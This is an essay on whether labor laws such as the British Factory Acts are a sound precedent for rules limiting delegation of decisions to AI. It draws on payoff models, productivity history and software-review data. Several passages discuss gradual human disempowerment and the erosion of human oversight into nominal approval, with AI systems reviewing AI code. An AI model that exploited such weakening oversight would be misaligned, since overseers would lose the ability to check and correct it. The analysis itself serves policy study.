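# Why labor standards may be a poor precedent for limiting delegation to AI

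## The argument from labor standards to limits on AI delegation

Labor standards are legal minimums for working conditions, such as a minimum age for employment, a maximum working day or a rule that dangerous machines must have guards. Most industrial countries adopted them during the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Supporters argued partly that no single employer could afford to treat workers decently if its competitors did not. A similar argument is now made about delegation to AI, which means letting AI systems make or carry out decisions that people previously made, with people deciding little or nothing in each case. Firms and governments have begun to do this. A limit on delegation is a rule that keeps some decisions, or some share of the work, with people. Unlike a limit on developing AI models, it would let a company train as strong a system as it liked but could still require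 a person to decide who gets a mortgage.

Labor law seems to offer a precedent for limiting delegation to AI. Rival employers, and later rival states, mostly stopped undercutting one another by having children work longer hours. Perhaps rivals can likewise refrain from delegating everything to AI. Whether this inference holds depends on why the labor rules worked and whether those reasons apply to AI.

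### Why obedient AI could still push people aside

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. Researchers are working on one remedy, intent alignment, which means that an AI system tries to do what its user or owner wants. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could still lose control of their own institutions even if intent alignment were perfect. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them step by step, without a sudden takeover.

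Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that institutions serve people for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and institutions need people to function. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labor and consumer spending makes up roughly 70% of it, so an economy that ignored workers and shoppers would break down. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. The paper cites states that live on oil revenue as an example of what happens when that need weakens, since rulers who can fund themselves without taxing citizens have less reason to listen to them. If AI replaced enough workers, officials and soldiers, the need for people would weaken everywhere. Deliberate steering would also get harder, because strikers have little leverage when their employer can replace them with machines.

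This can happen without anyone intending it. As AI systems improve, firms will hand over not only routine tasks but also decisions about investment, purchasing and the allocation of resources, because the systems will make those decisions faster and eventually better. A company that insists on strict human oversight will be at a disadvantage, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to grow, possibly until the company cannot compete at all. For example, if one insurer has its staff read every claim and another lets an AI system settle claims in seconds, the second would take the first's customers, with its system doing exactly what the owners instructed.

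States face the same pressure from abroad, since a government that relies on people for defense, economic development or regulation may fall behind one that gives more power to AI. Labor law adds to the pressure to delegate. Employers of people owe minimum wages, safety measures, social contributions and taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI systems carry few equivalent costs. A standard that protects workers can therefore also widen the price gap between a worker and a machine.

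People can lose control of AI even if every system is intent-aligned and stops when its owner tells it to. Each owner can stop only its own system, and an owner who stops alone loses to those who carry on. This argument is open to serious doubt, because *Gradual Disempowerment* reasons from incentives, reports no measured case of the whole process it describes, and relies on the expectation that AI will match or beat people at nearly all cognitive work. If human judgment keeps adding something that customers will pay for, the firms that keep people in charge will win, and nobody will need a rule.

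### The choice facing two firms

In this example, two firms in the same trade each decide whether to limit delegation or delegate freely. The numbers represent how well each firm does, with firm A's result first in each pair.

| | Firm B limits delegation | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A limits delegation** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A delegates** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B limits delegation, A gets 3 by limiting too and 4 by delegating, since it can undercut a slower rival. If B delegates, A gets 0 by limiting, because its customers leave, and 2 by delegating. A does better by delegating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both delegate and get 2, though each would get 3 if both limited delegation. In a collective action problem like this one, each party gains by dropping a restraint whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all kept it.

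A rule that binds both firms, enforced by an inspector and a fine, changes these payoffs. If the fine is 5 and the inspector catches half of all breaches, a firm that delegates expects to lose 2.5. Delegating alone is then worth 1.5 instead of 4, and delegating alongside the rival is worth −0.5 instead of 2. Firm A now does better by limiting delegation whatever B does, because it gets 3 rather than 1.5 if B limits, and 0 rather than −0.5 if B delegates.

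The rule's effect depends on the expected penalty. If it is above 2, each firm does better by limiting delegation, whatever its rival does. If it is between 1 and 2, each firm follows the rule only as long as it expects the other to, so the same law can hold for years and then collapse. If it is below 1, the rule changes nothing. For example, if the fine is still 5 but the inspector catches one breach in ten, the expected penalty is 0.5 and both firms go back to delegating.

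The table assumes that firms would rather all limit delegation (3 each) than all delegate (2 each), and this assumption needs defending. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) offers a possible reason. In its model, each firm chooses what fraction of its workforce to replace with AI. A firm that automates keeps all the cost savings, but the workers it lays off spend less, and the firm loses only part of that spending while its rivals lose the rest. Each firm therefore does better by automating whatever the others do, and competition drives them all to automate too much. A universal basic income would raise living standards in the model but would not change this incentive. The model concerns jobs more than decisions, and the problem would shrink if laid-off workers soon found new kinds of work, as they largely have in the past. If delegation caused firms no such loss, they might all prefer to delegate,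 and the harm would fall on outsiders. A government could still want a rule in that case, but it could not count on firms to want one.

The two firms could promise each other to hold back. Firms that compete year after year can sometimes sustain such a promise by punishing whoever breaks it, provided they are patient and can see what the other does. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, however, no voluntary agreement enforces itself, because each firm gains by breaking it. American antitrust law is a further obstacle. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that in a coordinated pause in AI development, rival companies would be agreeing with one another to hold their products back. A court that saw such a pact as a restriction on output would condemn it as illegal per se, without weighing the good reasons for it. A pact to keep work with people is different, but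 it would raise the same question. The common rule therefore probably has to be a public one rather than a private agreement.

### The labor precedent

The usual example is Britain, where Parliament in 1802 limited the working day of apprentices in cotton and woollen mills to twelve hours. Magistrates enforced the act badly, but Innes, in *Origins of the Factory Acts*, argues that it mattered because later reformers could say that Parliament had already accepted the principle and only had to decide how far to go. The act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, capped the hours of older children and teenagers, and created the first salaried inspectors. In 1844 Parliament extended the twelve-hour limit to women, cut children's day to six and a half hours and required guards on machinery, but also lowered the minimum age to eight. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited women and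 teenagers to ten hours a day. The act of 1850 set the times between which they could work, so that mill owners could no longer hide long days behind shifting rotas, and in exchange allowed an extra half hour.

Other governments used the British acts as models. In 1890 delegates from European states met in Berlin and recommended common minimum standards, including a working age of at least twelve, but no state had to adopt them. The peace settlement of 1919 created the International Labour Organization (ILO), whose conventions bind the countries that ratify them. Its founders worried about competition between countries, and wrote in its constitution that a nation that fails to adopt humane conditions stands in the way of others that want to improve theirs. The first ILO convention set an eight-hour day and a 48-hour week in industry.

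In June 2026, the ILO's conference adopted a convention on platform work that covers the use of algorithms to manage workers, according to Derechos Digitales' *New ILO convention recognizes AI as a tool for labor management* (2026). The digital-policy site Bot Populi adds that the convention's effect will depend first on how ratifying states write it into national law.

### The analogy in premises

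Writers on AI often invoke this history in passing. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), for instance, recommends auditing, antitrust vigilance and open standards for AI, "echoing nineteenth-century reforms in labor law and market regulation." An echo is hard to test. Spelled out as an argument for limits on delegation, the comparison runs like this:

1. Competition eroded restraint. Employers and states that protected workers lost ground to those that did not, and so came under pressure to stop.
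2. Common rules stopped the erosion, by making sure that those who kept the restraint did not lose to those who dropped it.
3. The conditions that made the common rules work also hold for delegation to AI.
4. So limits on delegation can work.

The argument concludes only that such limits can work, even if many fail. It depends most on premise 3, because the labor record could be exactly as its admirers describe it and still be no guide to AI. But premise 1 comes first, and it is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

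### Did competition erode restraint?

The best single piece of evidence comes from Finland and Sweden. In 1889 Finland limited the working day of children aged 12 to 14 to 6.5 hours. Its export firms found that they had lost their edge over rivals, and in 1891 Finland raised the limit to 8.5 hours. Sweden then raised its limit for 13-year-olds from 6 hours to 10. *Riding the Wave of Trade* (Huberman and Meissner, 2009) draws on the historian Rahikainen's account of this episode and presents it as direct evidence of a downward spiral. The episode follows the payoff table move by move, but it is only one case involving one age group, and neither country scrapped its limit.

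Elsewhere, competition seems to have kept rules from starting. Bismarck refused to set a normal working day for Germany, saying this would be possible only behind a Chinese wall, in a country that had no need of trade. The Swiss federal government held off from limiting hours in the early 1870s after cotton employers lobbied to protect their markets, and Canada postponed limits on women's work because of its North American competitors. These cases are weaker evidence than Finland's reversal. Employers' claims about foreign rivals are partly a bargaining position when they lobby, and Germany and Switzerland were still among the first countries with age limits. Huberman and Meissner themselves found, in their statistical analysis of the years before 1914, that trade tended to spread the stricter laws.

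Theory also suggests that trade can raise labor standards. In *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, Im and McLaren (2023) model employers who divide production into tasks and place each task in the country where it costs least, while each government sets the minimum working conditions that best suit its own citizens. In their model, better conditions reduce workers' productivity and therefore their wages. When a closed country opens to trade, wages rise and workers value better conditions more relative to further pay, so the government sets stricter standards. Governments set standards higher than is efficient because foreign consumers pay part of the cost.

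Another result of the model partly supports the worry. When a new country joins a group of trading countries, labor standards in the group weaken if the newcomer's workers have very similar skills and strengthen if the newcomer is very different. Critics of globalization often cite Bangladesh, where the Rana Plaza garment factory collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 workers. Tighter enforcement of safety rules afterward seems to have driven some Western orders to Vietnam, Indonesia and Cambodia, which compete for the same work.

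How far to trust the model depends on how well it describes workers. It assumes that they accept lower wages in return for better conditions, and that employers compete for them by offering the mix they like best. In the model, unregulated employers therefore already provide the efficient conditions, and the trap in the payoff table never arises. This may be a fair description of an adult who can compare jobs, but it is a poor one of an apprentice child in a cotton mill. Im and McLaren also had no good way to test their result, because nobody has high-quality, internationally comparable data on working conditions.

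So premise 1 holds only in a weaker form. Competition between close substitutes can push standards down, and fear of competition can keep them from rising, but trade in general does not reduce them to the minimum. The weaker form fits AI quite well, because two insurers selling the same policy in the same city are very close substitutes. Im and McLaren's workers also get higher pay in return for worse conditions, whereas most of the people who lose influence when firms delegate to AI are not party to any bargain that could compensate them. If anything, competition seems more likely to erode limits on delegation than labor standards in cotton mills. That strengthens the case for wanting a common rule but leaves open whether one would hold.

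### One structure, different severity

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) is the fullest attempt to analyze working hours and AI in a single formal framework, and its conclusions about both are pessimistic. It is a preliminary working paper by a single author, who wrote it with AI assistance and asks specialists for criticism, so it deserves a careful reading but not much deference. Its AI case concerns the development of powerful models rather than delegation to AI.

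Dasdan lists five conditions that together produce a trap: there are several independent players; each chooses between restraint and advantage, and its choice harms the others; each gains by dropping restraint whatever the others do; everyone likes the result less than shared restraint; and there are serious obstacles to enforcement. He argues that working hours meet all five. When productivity rises, a firm can cut hours and keep output steady, or keep hours and sell more. Each firm prefers to sell more, which he says is why Keynes's 1930 forecast of a 15-hour working week never came true. His proof assumes that the profit from extra market share exceeds the cost of the extra labor. He defends this assumption from history, since firms have usually chosen expansion, but does not derive it. He says AI developers face the same choice between slowing down and speeding up.

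Dasdan also measures how bad each trap is by rating five conditions low, medium, high or extreme. He scores these ratings 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and his index is the geometric mean of the five scores, or the fifth root of their product. Working hours come out at 251 and the governance of transformative AI at 3,981. Raising any one rating by a single step multiplies the index by about 1.6, so this sixteenfold gap comes from six steps, each of which is his judgment. For current AI competition, where laggards survive, he gives about 1,000, but the ratings he lists yield nearly 1,600 by his own formula. He calls the index a heuristic, and it is hard to get more from it than an opinion that AI is the harder case.

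By the reasoning in Dasdan's own proof, the trap disappears if a central authority can bind the players or if they can detect and punish breaches. Parliament had such authority over the mill owners in 1833, but nobody had it over Finland and Sweden in 1891. The labor record is therefore much better evidence about rules a government imposes on firms in its own territory than about restraint between governments, and the same distinction will apply to AI.

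Dasdan also counts working hours as a failure, although the argument for limits on delegation usually treats them as a success. Germans work about 1,350 hours a year against 1,800 in the United States, and he calls even the German figure a partial and costly success, far from the 780 hours implied by Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week. But the research he cites also shows annual hours in industrial countries falling from over 3,000 in 1870 to roughly 1,800 by 2000, and he credits the reductions between the 1890s and the 1940s mainly to labor movements and legislation. For the argument to work, it is enough that labor law enforced a limit that competitors would otherwise have broken, even if it did not deliver the fifteen-hour week.

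### Which differences matter, and for which limits

A relevant disanalogy is a difference between two cases that affects the reason the precedent worked. Victorian mills ran on steam and AI runs on electricity, but this difference is irrelevant because steam played no part in why mill owners obeyed the law. They obeyed partly because an inspector could walk in and see children at the machines, so a difference in how easily inspectors can see violations would be relevant.

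The payoff table offers a rough way to sort the candidate differences. A difference matters if it changes a payoff, the fine, or the chance of getting caught, or if it removes the authority that imposes the fine. Suppose that delegating alone were worth 10 to a firm instead of 4. With the same fine of 5 and even chance of detection, the firm would expect 7.5 from breaking the rule and 3 from keeping it, so the rule would fail. Only an expected penalty above 7 would restore it. Differences can also make the rule easier to enforce. If breaches were easier to detect in AI than in a mill, a smaller fine would be enough.

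The answer also depends on the kind of limit, because people use "limit on delegation" for at least three kinds of rule. One kind bans a use outright, such as a rule that no AI system may decide whether a prisoner gets parole. The closest parallel in labor law is the minimum working age.

Another kind of limit requires human sign-off. An AI system may prepare a decision, but a person must approve it before it takes effect, much as a safety rule might require a supervisor to check a machine before anyone starts it. The characteristic weakness of this limit is nominal oversight, in which a person formally approves an AI system's decisions without judging them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can closely oversee AI labor, given its speed, scale and complexity. They describe politicians who still formally make the decisions but rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to draft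 them and even what the existing law is.

The remaining kind sets a minimum human share of the work. For example, an insurer might have to let its staff settle at least a fifth of all claims without AI. Such a rule resembles a limit on hours because it caps a quantity, which someone has to be able to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators that come close, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. They propose these for monitoring, and a regulator would need much firmer figures to punish firms over them.

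Banning AI from a few grave decisions reduces output only slightly, so there is little temptation to break the ban; in the payoff table, the 4 falls toward the 3. But gradual disempowerment depends on the total amount of delegation, and a country could forbid AI parole boards while handing over nearly everything else. A minimum share of human work would limit the total directly, but it is the rule firms would gain most by breaking, since it applies to every task that AI does more cheaply. Rivals' success in keeping small children out of mills is therefore better evidence for a ban on AI parole decisions than for a minimum share of human work, whose closest precedent is the longer and more contested fight over working hours.

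## Added costs and forgone productivity

A shorter working day made cloth a little more expensive, but a limit on delegation might give up most of what AI has to offer, because the gains come from delegating. A mill owner who broke the hours law gained a few percent, while a firm that broke a limit on delegation might multiply its output, and deterring it would then take a far larger fine.

The loss from limiting delegation to AI would be mostly a forgone gain, meaning the output or advantage that someone gives up by keeping the limits, rather than money spent on complying with them. Unlike the price of a machine guard, which appears in a firm's accounts and stays roughly the same from year to year, a forgone gain goes unrecorded and grows whenever the forbidden technology improves.

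### What a shorter day adds to costs

When a rule makes labor more expensive, the effect on the finished product depends on how much of its cost is labor:

rise in unit cost = labor's share of cost × rise in unit labor cost

Unit labor cost is the wages a firm pays per unit of output. Suppose a mill cuts its day from 12 hours to 10 at the same daily pay, and its workers, being less tired, produce 10% more per hour. Daily output falls from 12 units to 11 while wages stay the same, so unit labor cost rises by about 9%. If labor is 30% of the mill's costs, total cost per unit rises by about 2.7%. It would have risen by 6% if hourly output had not changed, and would have stayed the same if hourly output had risen by 20%.

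The formula leaves out machinery. A mill that closes two hours earlier still pays for its looms and building, but spreads that expense over fewer units. If these fixed charges are another 20% of cost, they add about 1.8 points, for a total of 4.5%. An owner with expensive machines and thin margins therefore had more to lose than the effect on wage costs alone, and employers argued against shorter hours on this basis.

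### What employers predicted

The Oxford economist Nassau Senior made the most famous version of that case in *Letters on the Factory Act*. The law then limited any mill that employed people under 18, which meant nearly every mill, to an average of eleven and a half hours a day. Senior imagined a mill with yearly sales of £115,000 and divided its day into 23 half-hours, each of which brought in £5,000 a year. He calculated that the first twenty replaced the owner's capital of £100,000, the next covered wear on the mill and machinery, and the last two produced the net profit of £10,000. He concluded that if Parliament shortened the day by an hour, the mill would lose its net profit, and that a cut of an hour and a half would eliminate even gross profit. Marx later quoted the calculation in *Capital*, and the online library Bibliomania reproduces it.

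The Spectator, a London weekly, set out the same reasoning in June 1837. It argued that improvements made the best machinery obsolete within eight or nine years, so owners had a reason to run it as long as they could each day.

Senior wrongly treated £100,000 as a sum the mill had to earn back whatever its hours. A mill that closes an hour earlier spins less cotton and so buys less. Senior allowed for this when he considered a longer day, adding about £2,600 of working capital for an extra hour and a half, but he deducted nothing for a shorter one. Suppose raw cotton accounted for £60,000 of the £100,000. Losing an hour would then cut sales by £10,000 and the cotton bill by about £5,200, so profit would roughly halve. If the workers also produced 5% more per hour, profit would fall only to about £7,700.

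He also assumed that prices would stay the same. That is reasonable if one mill shortens its day alone, but if every mill does so, less cloth reaches the market and customers pay part of the cost through higher prices. Foreign mills with longer hours limit how far prices can rise.

The Peel Web's *Hours of Work*, a page on a British history site, attributes delays in factory legislation to Senior's ideas. Parliament still passed the Ten Hours Act in 1847, and the British cotton industry kept expanding for decades. Demand for cloth was also growing, so this expansion does not show that the law cost little, but cutting the last hour of work clearly did not eliminate profits.

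### What happened to output when hours fell

Some employers had found that extra hours added little output. One manufacturer, whose account appears on The Peel Web, had a rush of orders and asked about 30 young women in his Manchester warehouse to work 12 hours a day instead of 11. By the end of the week they had done barely more work. He then asked for 13 hours, and they did less. He also said workers did more bad work in the last hour or two of the day than in all the hours before.

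William Mather, a member of Parliament and the head of Mather and Platt, an engineering firm with works at Salford, near Manchester, ran a more careful trial in 1893. For a year he cut the working week from 53 hours to 48 without cutting wages. The men always had breakfast before they started, and the firm took care to avoid overtime. As The Spectator reported in 1894, output was as great as before, and the men were more punctual and lost less time. The firm lost 0.4% on wages but saved exactly that much on gas, fuel, lubricants and wear on machinery. Since the men worked 9.4% fewer hours, they must have produced about 10% more in each hour.

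The government was impressed enough to introduce a 48-hour week at its own factories in Woolwich. But the trial covered one firm, compared only the trial year with the period before it, and took place during a depression, when workers had reason to fear for their jobs. Mather, however, did not believe his men had made a special effort. Most private employers doubted his findings, and the 48-hour week became the norm in British industry only about 25 years later.

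Those doubts matter for the analogy because if shorter hours had cost nothing, each employer would have done well to adopt them alone, and there would have been no collective action problem for a law to solve. Mather himself opposed a law and wanted each trade to settle its own hours by agreement. So the more fully shorter hours paid for themselves, the less the labor precedent shows about how to get rivals to accept a real sacrifice.

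Better evidence comes from the First World War. In 1914 the British government suspended its rules on working hours in factories making war material, and weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common for men. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalyzes records of hours and output that investigators collected for a government committee. The main data are 122 weekly observations, mostly from 1916, on four groups of workers in a large factory in the English Midlands: about 100 women turning fuze bodies, 40 women cutting screw threads, 56 men on heavier work and 15 youths. Their hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week, depending on holidays, sickness, shortages of material and the army's demand for shells.

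Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above 49, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers produced about as much in 56 hours as in 70. A week that included Sunday work yielded about 10% less output than a week of equal hours with a day of rest. Pencavel estimates that six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days.

These results come from a small set of observations in unusual circumstances. Patriotism may have hidden some fatigue. The sickest workers were at home, so the data probably understate the damage done by long hours. Most of the workers were on piece rates, so they had reason to keep up their pace. The result also did not hold for a separate set of 43 women, most of whom worked fewer than 49 hours. Their output rose in proportion to hours throughout. Records of shells made in each hour of a shift show that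 workers slowed down late in the day but still added some output in the last hour.

The cost of a limit on hours depends on how long the workweek was before it. In a factory like the one in the Midlands, a cut from 72 hours to 60 would have reduced output little, if at all. A cut from 48 to 40 would have reduced output by a sixth and, at the same weekly pay, raised unit labor cost by 20%. The early British acts applied to weeks of about 69 hours, so their first reductions probably cost little.

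Even this depends on the trade. Tom Mann, a British trade union leader, wrote in 1891 that most Lancashire cotton workers opposed shorter hours. They feared that they could not produce more per hour and that their wages would fall, and they thought foreign competition ruled out shorter hours unless competitors shortened theirs too.

Workers sometimes paid for part of the cut in hours through smaller wage increases. *The shorter working week in engineering*, a study of a much later round of agreements in British industry, surveyed factory managers, who expected a two-hour cut in the week to add less than 1% to their manual labor costs. They expected productivity improvements and smaller wage increases to absorb more than half of the cost. These were expectations, and managers who had just signed an agreement had some reason to make it look good.

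The cost to any one country also depended on what its rivals did. Scott and Spadavecchia (2011), in *Did the 48-Hour Week Damage Britain's Industrial Competitiveness?*, observe that critics who blame the 48-hour week of 1919 for Britain's low relative productivity largely ignore the rise in hourly output and the adoption of the same week by almost every other industrial country. Most of those countries cut their hours by more than Britain did.

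### The arithmetic of a required human share

Shorter working hours made up for part of the lost time because less tired workers produced more per hour. A rule that keeps work with people brings no similar gain, because AI systems do not tire, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. Their owners can also copy them for the cost of computing power, whereas training a human expert takes years.

Suppose that a rule reserves a share *h* of the work for people, measured by the time the work would take without AI, and that AI does the rest *s* times faster. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl devised to describe the limits of parallel computing, gives the overall speed:

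overall speed = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

For example, an insurer has 1,000 hours of claims work a month, and a rule requires its staff to do 100 of those hours. If AI is 20 times faster than people, it does the remaining 900 hours in 45. The job then takes 145 hours, which is 6.9 times faster than before. Without the rule, it would take 50 hours and be 20 times faster.

| How many times faster AI works | Overall speed with no rule | With 10% reserved for people | With 1% reserved for people |
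|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 16.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 91.0 |

The same rule reduces productivity more as AI improves. With 10% of the work reserved for people, the insurer loses about a tenth of its potential speed when AI is twice as fast as its staff and about nine-tenths when AI is 100 times as fast. However fast AI becomes, the job can never be done more than ten times faster than without AI, because the staff must still work their 100 hours. By contrast, a ten-hour limit on the working day reduced a mill's output by roughly the same proportion whether its looms were slow or fast.

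This is the best argument for treating the labor precedent as a poor one, but it depends on several assumptions. The formula applies only if people and AI take turns. If the insurer's staff handle their tenth of the claims while AI handles the rest, the job takes only as long as the slower part, and ten people can do 100 hours of work in 10 hours. An employer can therefore often make up the lost time by hiring more people. Hiring does not help when one step has to wait for another, as when a person must approve each decision before the next can begin. It also does not help when seconds matter, as in combat, where the harm from a delay could be far worse than lost money.

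Another assumption is that the work reserved for people grows in step with output, which need not be true of every limit. For example, a rule might require people to set the insurer's claims policy, a task that takes 100 hours a month however many claims arrive. In a month of 1,000 hours, AI working for the other 900 would then do as much as people could do in 18,000 hours, so the insurer would keep about 90% of the gain. However, people would make a shrinking fraction of all decisions, which a minimum share is meant to prevent.

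The formula also assumes that AI does the work as well as people do. If AI makes mistakes that people catch, human review has value, and a sensible firm would pay for some of it without any rule. If something other than thinking limits the pace of the work, such as the time concrete takes to dry, the rule may cause no delay.

Amdahl's law measures time, whereas the formula for the working day measured cost, and the comparison changes when both are measured in cost. If a firm has costs of 100, including 30 for labor, and AI can do every task for a twentieth of the wage, delegating everything cuts its labor cost to 1.5 and its total cost to 71.5. If the firm must leave 10% of the work to people, its total cost is about 74.4, or 4% higher, which is about what the ten-hour day cost the mill in the earlier example. Even if AI were free, the rule would raise this firm's costs by only about 4.3%.

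The claim that limits on delegation sacrifice its main gain is therefore too general. For a manufacturer or a supermarket, where most of the cost is materials, energy and buildings, requiring a modest human share of the work would add a few percent to costs, as labor standards did. For a firm whose only real cost is labor, such as a software company or a law firm, the same rule would make the service cost 2.9 times as much as under full delegation if AI costs a twentieth of the wage, and about 11 times as much if it costs a hundredth. Even the manufacturer's costs would be about 20% higher than with full delegation if it had to leave half of the work to people.

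### How much AI adds now

These examples assume speeds that AI may reach in some kinds of work but has not reached in most firms. Software companies are a good place to measure the present gain, because they have adopted AI quickly and keep detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. His measure of output was the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually check before the company accepts, or merges, it.

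The company roughly reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among developers whose use had stayed the same. In their main estimate, AI raised output by about 46%. Methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI gave a much smaller average gain, about 14% in one case, but He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

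Even the larger figure is not a measure of value, because He and colleagues could not determine how much the extra code accomplished. They did find that the added changes were bigger and contained more new features, which suggests that developers were not just splitting up their work to hit the target. The gain was also small and statistically uncertain in the company's older code. Spending on one of the AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Because the company was eager to adopt AI and put no limit on AI budgets, its results are closer to an upper bound than to an average. Results in the earlier studies that He and colleagues review range from experienced open-source developers working 19% more slowly with AI to developers finishing isolated tasks 21–56% faster.

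If AI makes a team 1.46 times as productive, a rule reserving a tenth of the work for people would lower that to about 1.4. In practice, the rule would probably not lower productivity at all, because developers still do far more than a tenth of the work themselves. A limit on delegation adopted now would therefore reduce output very little, much like the first cuts to a 70-hour week.

Rules that require people to check the work are different. At this company, the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review also became less detailed, as the share of changes on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that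 people approved without comment stayed near 50%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a stricter rule would have reduced the company's output. The number of reviews with a human comment grew by about two-thirds over the period. If the company had been required to keep the old 39% share, and its reviewers could have written no more of these reviews than they did, it could have handled about 1.7 times its earlier volume of changes instead of 3.1 times. It could also have hired or trained more reviewers, so the true loss would have been smaller. A rule that accepted approvals without comment would have reduced output much less, but it would have secured little more than nominal oversight.

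The company's losses from reviewing less are less clear. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to fix bugs than to add features after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. If that damage is real, a review rule costs less than it seems to, because it prevents losses that the company has not yet recognized.

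Other software projects show a similar drift, though with much variation. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing when there was any. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in open-source AI research and development projects reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, typically by about 8 percentage points. But this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so it may reflect a few heavy users more than AI-written code in general.

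### When a firm's gain is its rivals' loss

So far, the cost of a limit has meant the cost to the firm that follows it. Society loses less than the firm does if part of the firm's gain from delegating comes at other firms' expense. This happens in the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* because laid-off workers buy less from every firm, and the model gives a way to measure how much of the gain this accounts for.

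Suppose the wage for a task is 1 and AI does it for 0.30, so automating it saves 0.70. Fitting AI into the business gets harder as a firm automates more, which adds a cost that rises steadily from 0 for the first task to 1 for the last. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, so they lose 0.7 per task. People spend half of their income on the industry's products, so each automated task reduces the industry's sales by 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. With seven equal firms, the one that automates loses a seventh of this, or 0.05, and its rivals lose the other 0.30.

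A firm looking after itself automates until the extra cost of fitting in AI equals 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, so it automates 65% of its tasks. If the seven firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss of 0.35 and stop at 35%. In general, the model gives:

excess automation = lost sales per task × (1 − 1/number of firms) / integration cost

The integration cost in this formula is the rate at which integrating AI gets harder. It is 1 in the example, so the excess automation is 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30. More competition increases the excess because each firm bears a smaller share of the loss it causes. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, so it would not automate too much.

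Suppose all seven firms have automated 35% of their work. A firm that moves alone to 65% gains 4.5% of its original wage bill. If all seven move, each loses 4.5% instead, because the sales it loses through its rivals' layoffs outweigh its own savings. Workers' income in the industry also falls, from about 76% of its original level to about 55%. Between 35% and 65%, a firm's entire gain from automation comes from other firms' losses, so a common limit at 35% would leave both owners and workers better off.

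A limit of this kind benefits the industry as a whole, but each firm still has an incentive to break it. To deter a breach, the expected penalty has to exceed the 4.5% that a single firm would gain, even though society gains nothing from the breach. Better AI strengthens the incentive. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap*, when AI produces more per task than a worker, each firm automates further to take customers from its rivals, but market shares don't change because every firm does the same.

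The model measures money and leaves out much of the benefit to customers, who can buy more with each dollar when AI makes goods cheaper, so it does not show that AI's productivity gains are illusory. It also covers one industry in one period, so it has no central bank to respond to weak spending. *The AI Layoff Trap* acknowledges that layoffs have not yet happened on the scale needed to detect the effect. The model's result depends on how much income displaced workers recover. Firms automate the right amount if workers recover all of it and too little if workers move to better-paid jobs, in which case a limit on delegation would add to the loss.

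## Whether the rule works with or against new machinery

The cost of a rule depends on how good the available technology is, but a rule can also change which machines firms buy and which ones inventors think are worth building. Labor standards made some kinds of labor more expensive and others unavailable, which gave employers a reason to mechanize. A limit on delegation restricts the machine itself, so a firm can't lawfully avoid the expense of people by buying one.

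### Why dearer labor brings in machines

An owner who cares only about cost buys a machine once it can do a task for less than a worker's wage. Marx pointed out in *Capital Volume One* that the owner compares the machine's cost with the wages it saves, not with the amount of work it saves, so very low wages can keep a good machine out of use. His example was an American stone-breaking machine that the English did not use, because English stone-breakers earned so little that the machine would have raised costs.

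A labor standard raises *w*, or removes the cheapest workers so that the owner has to compare the machine with an adult's wage. Some existing machines then become worth buying. The larger market gives engineers a reason to improve them, and over time *m* falls. Once the machine costs less than the banned labor would have, an employer loses nothing by obeying the law.

A limit on delegation requires the firm to pay the wage *w* even when the machine's cost *m* is lower. Each improvement in the machine widens the difference, so the firm gains more by breaking the rule.

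### What Marx saw in the Factory Acts

Marx argued in his chapter on machinery that the British Factory Acts sped up mechanization. In parts of the woollen industry, limits on children's hours meant a mill needed two sets of children to cover one day. Parents would not accept lower wages for a child who worked half the day, so owners replaced these "half-timers" with machines. He also wrote that mine owners turned to machinery only after Parliament banned women and young children from working underground.

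His best cases concern new techniques. Pottery manufacturers had insisted that they could not stop work at fixed times without spoiling their goods. Parliament brought them under the acts in 1864, and within sixteen months they had a new way of preparing liquid clay and new drying stoves that used less fuel. Their costs did not rise, and exports in 1865 exceeded the average of the previous three years by £138,628. In match factories, boys had kept dipping matches into melted phosphorus while they ate. Once the law made it necessary to save time, manufacturers adopted a dipping machine that kept the fumes away from the workers.

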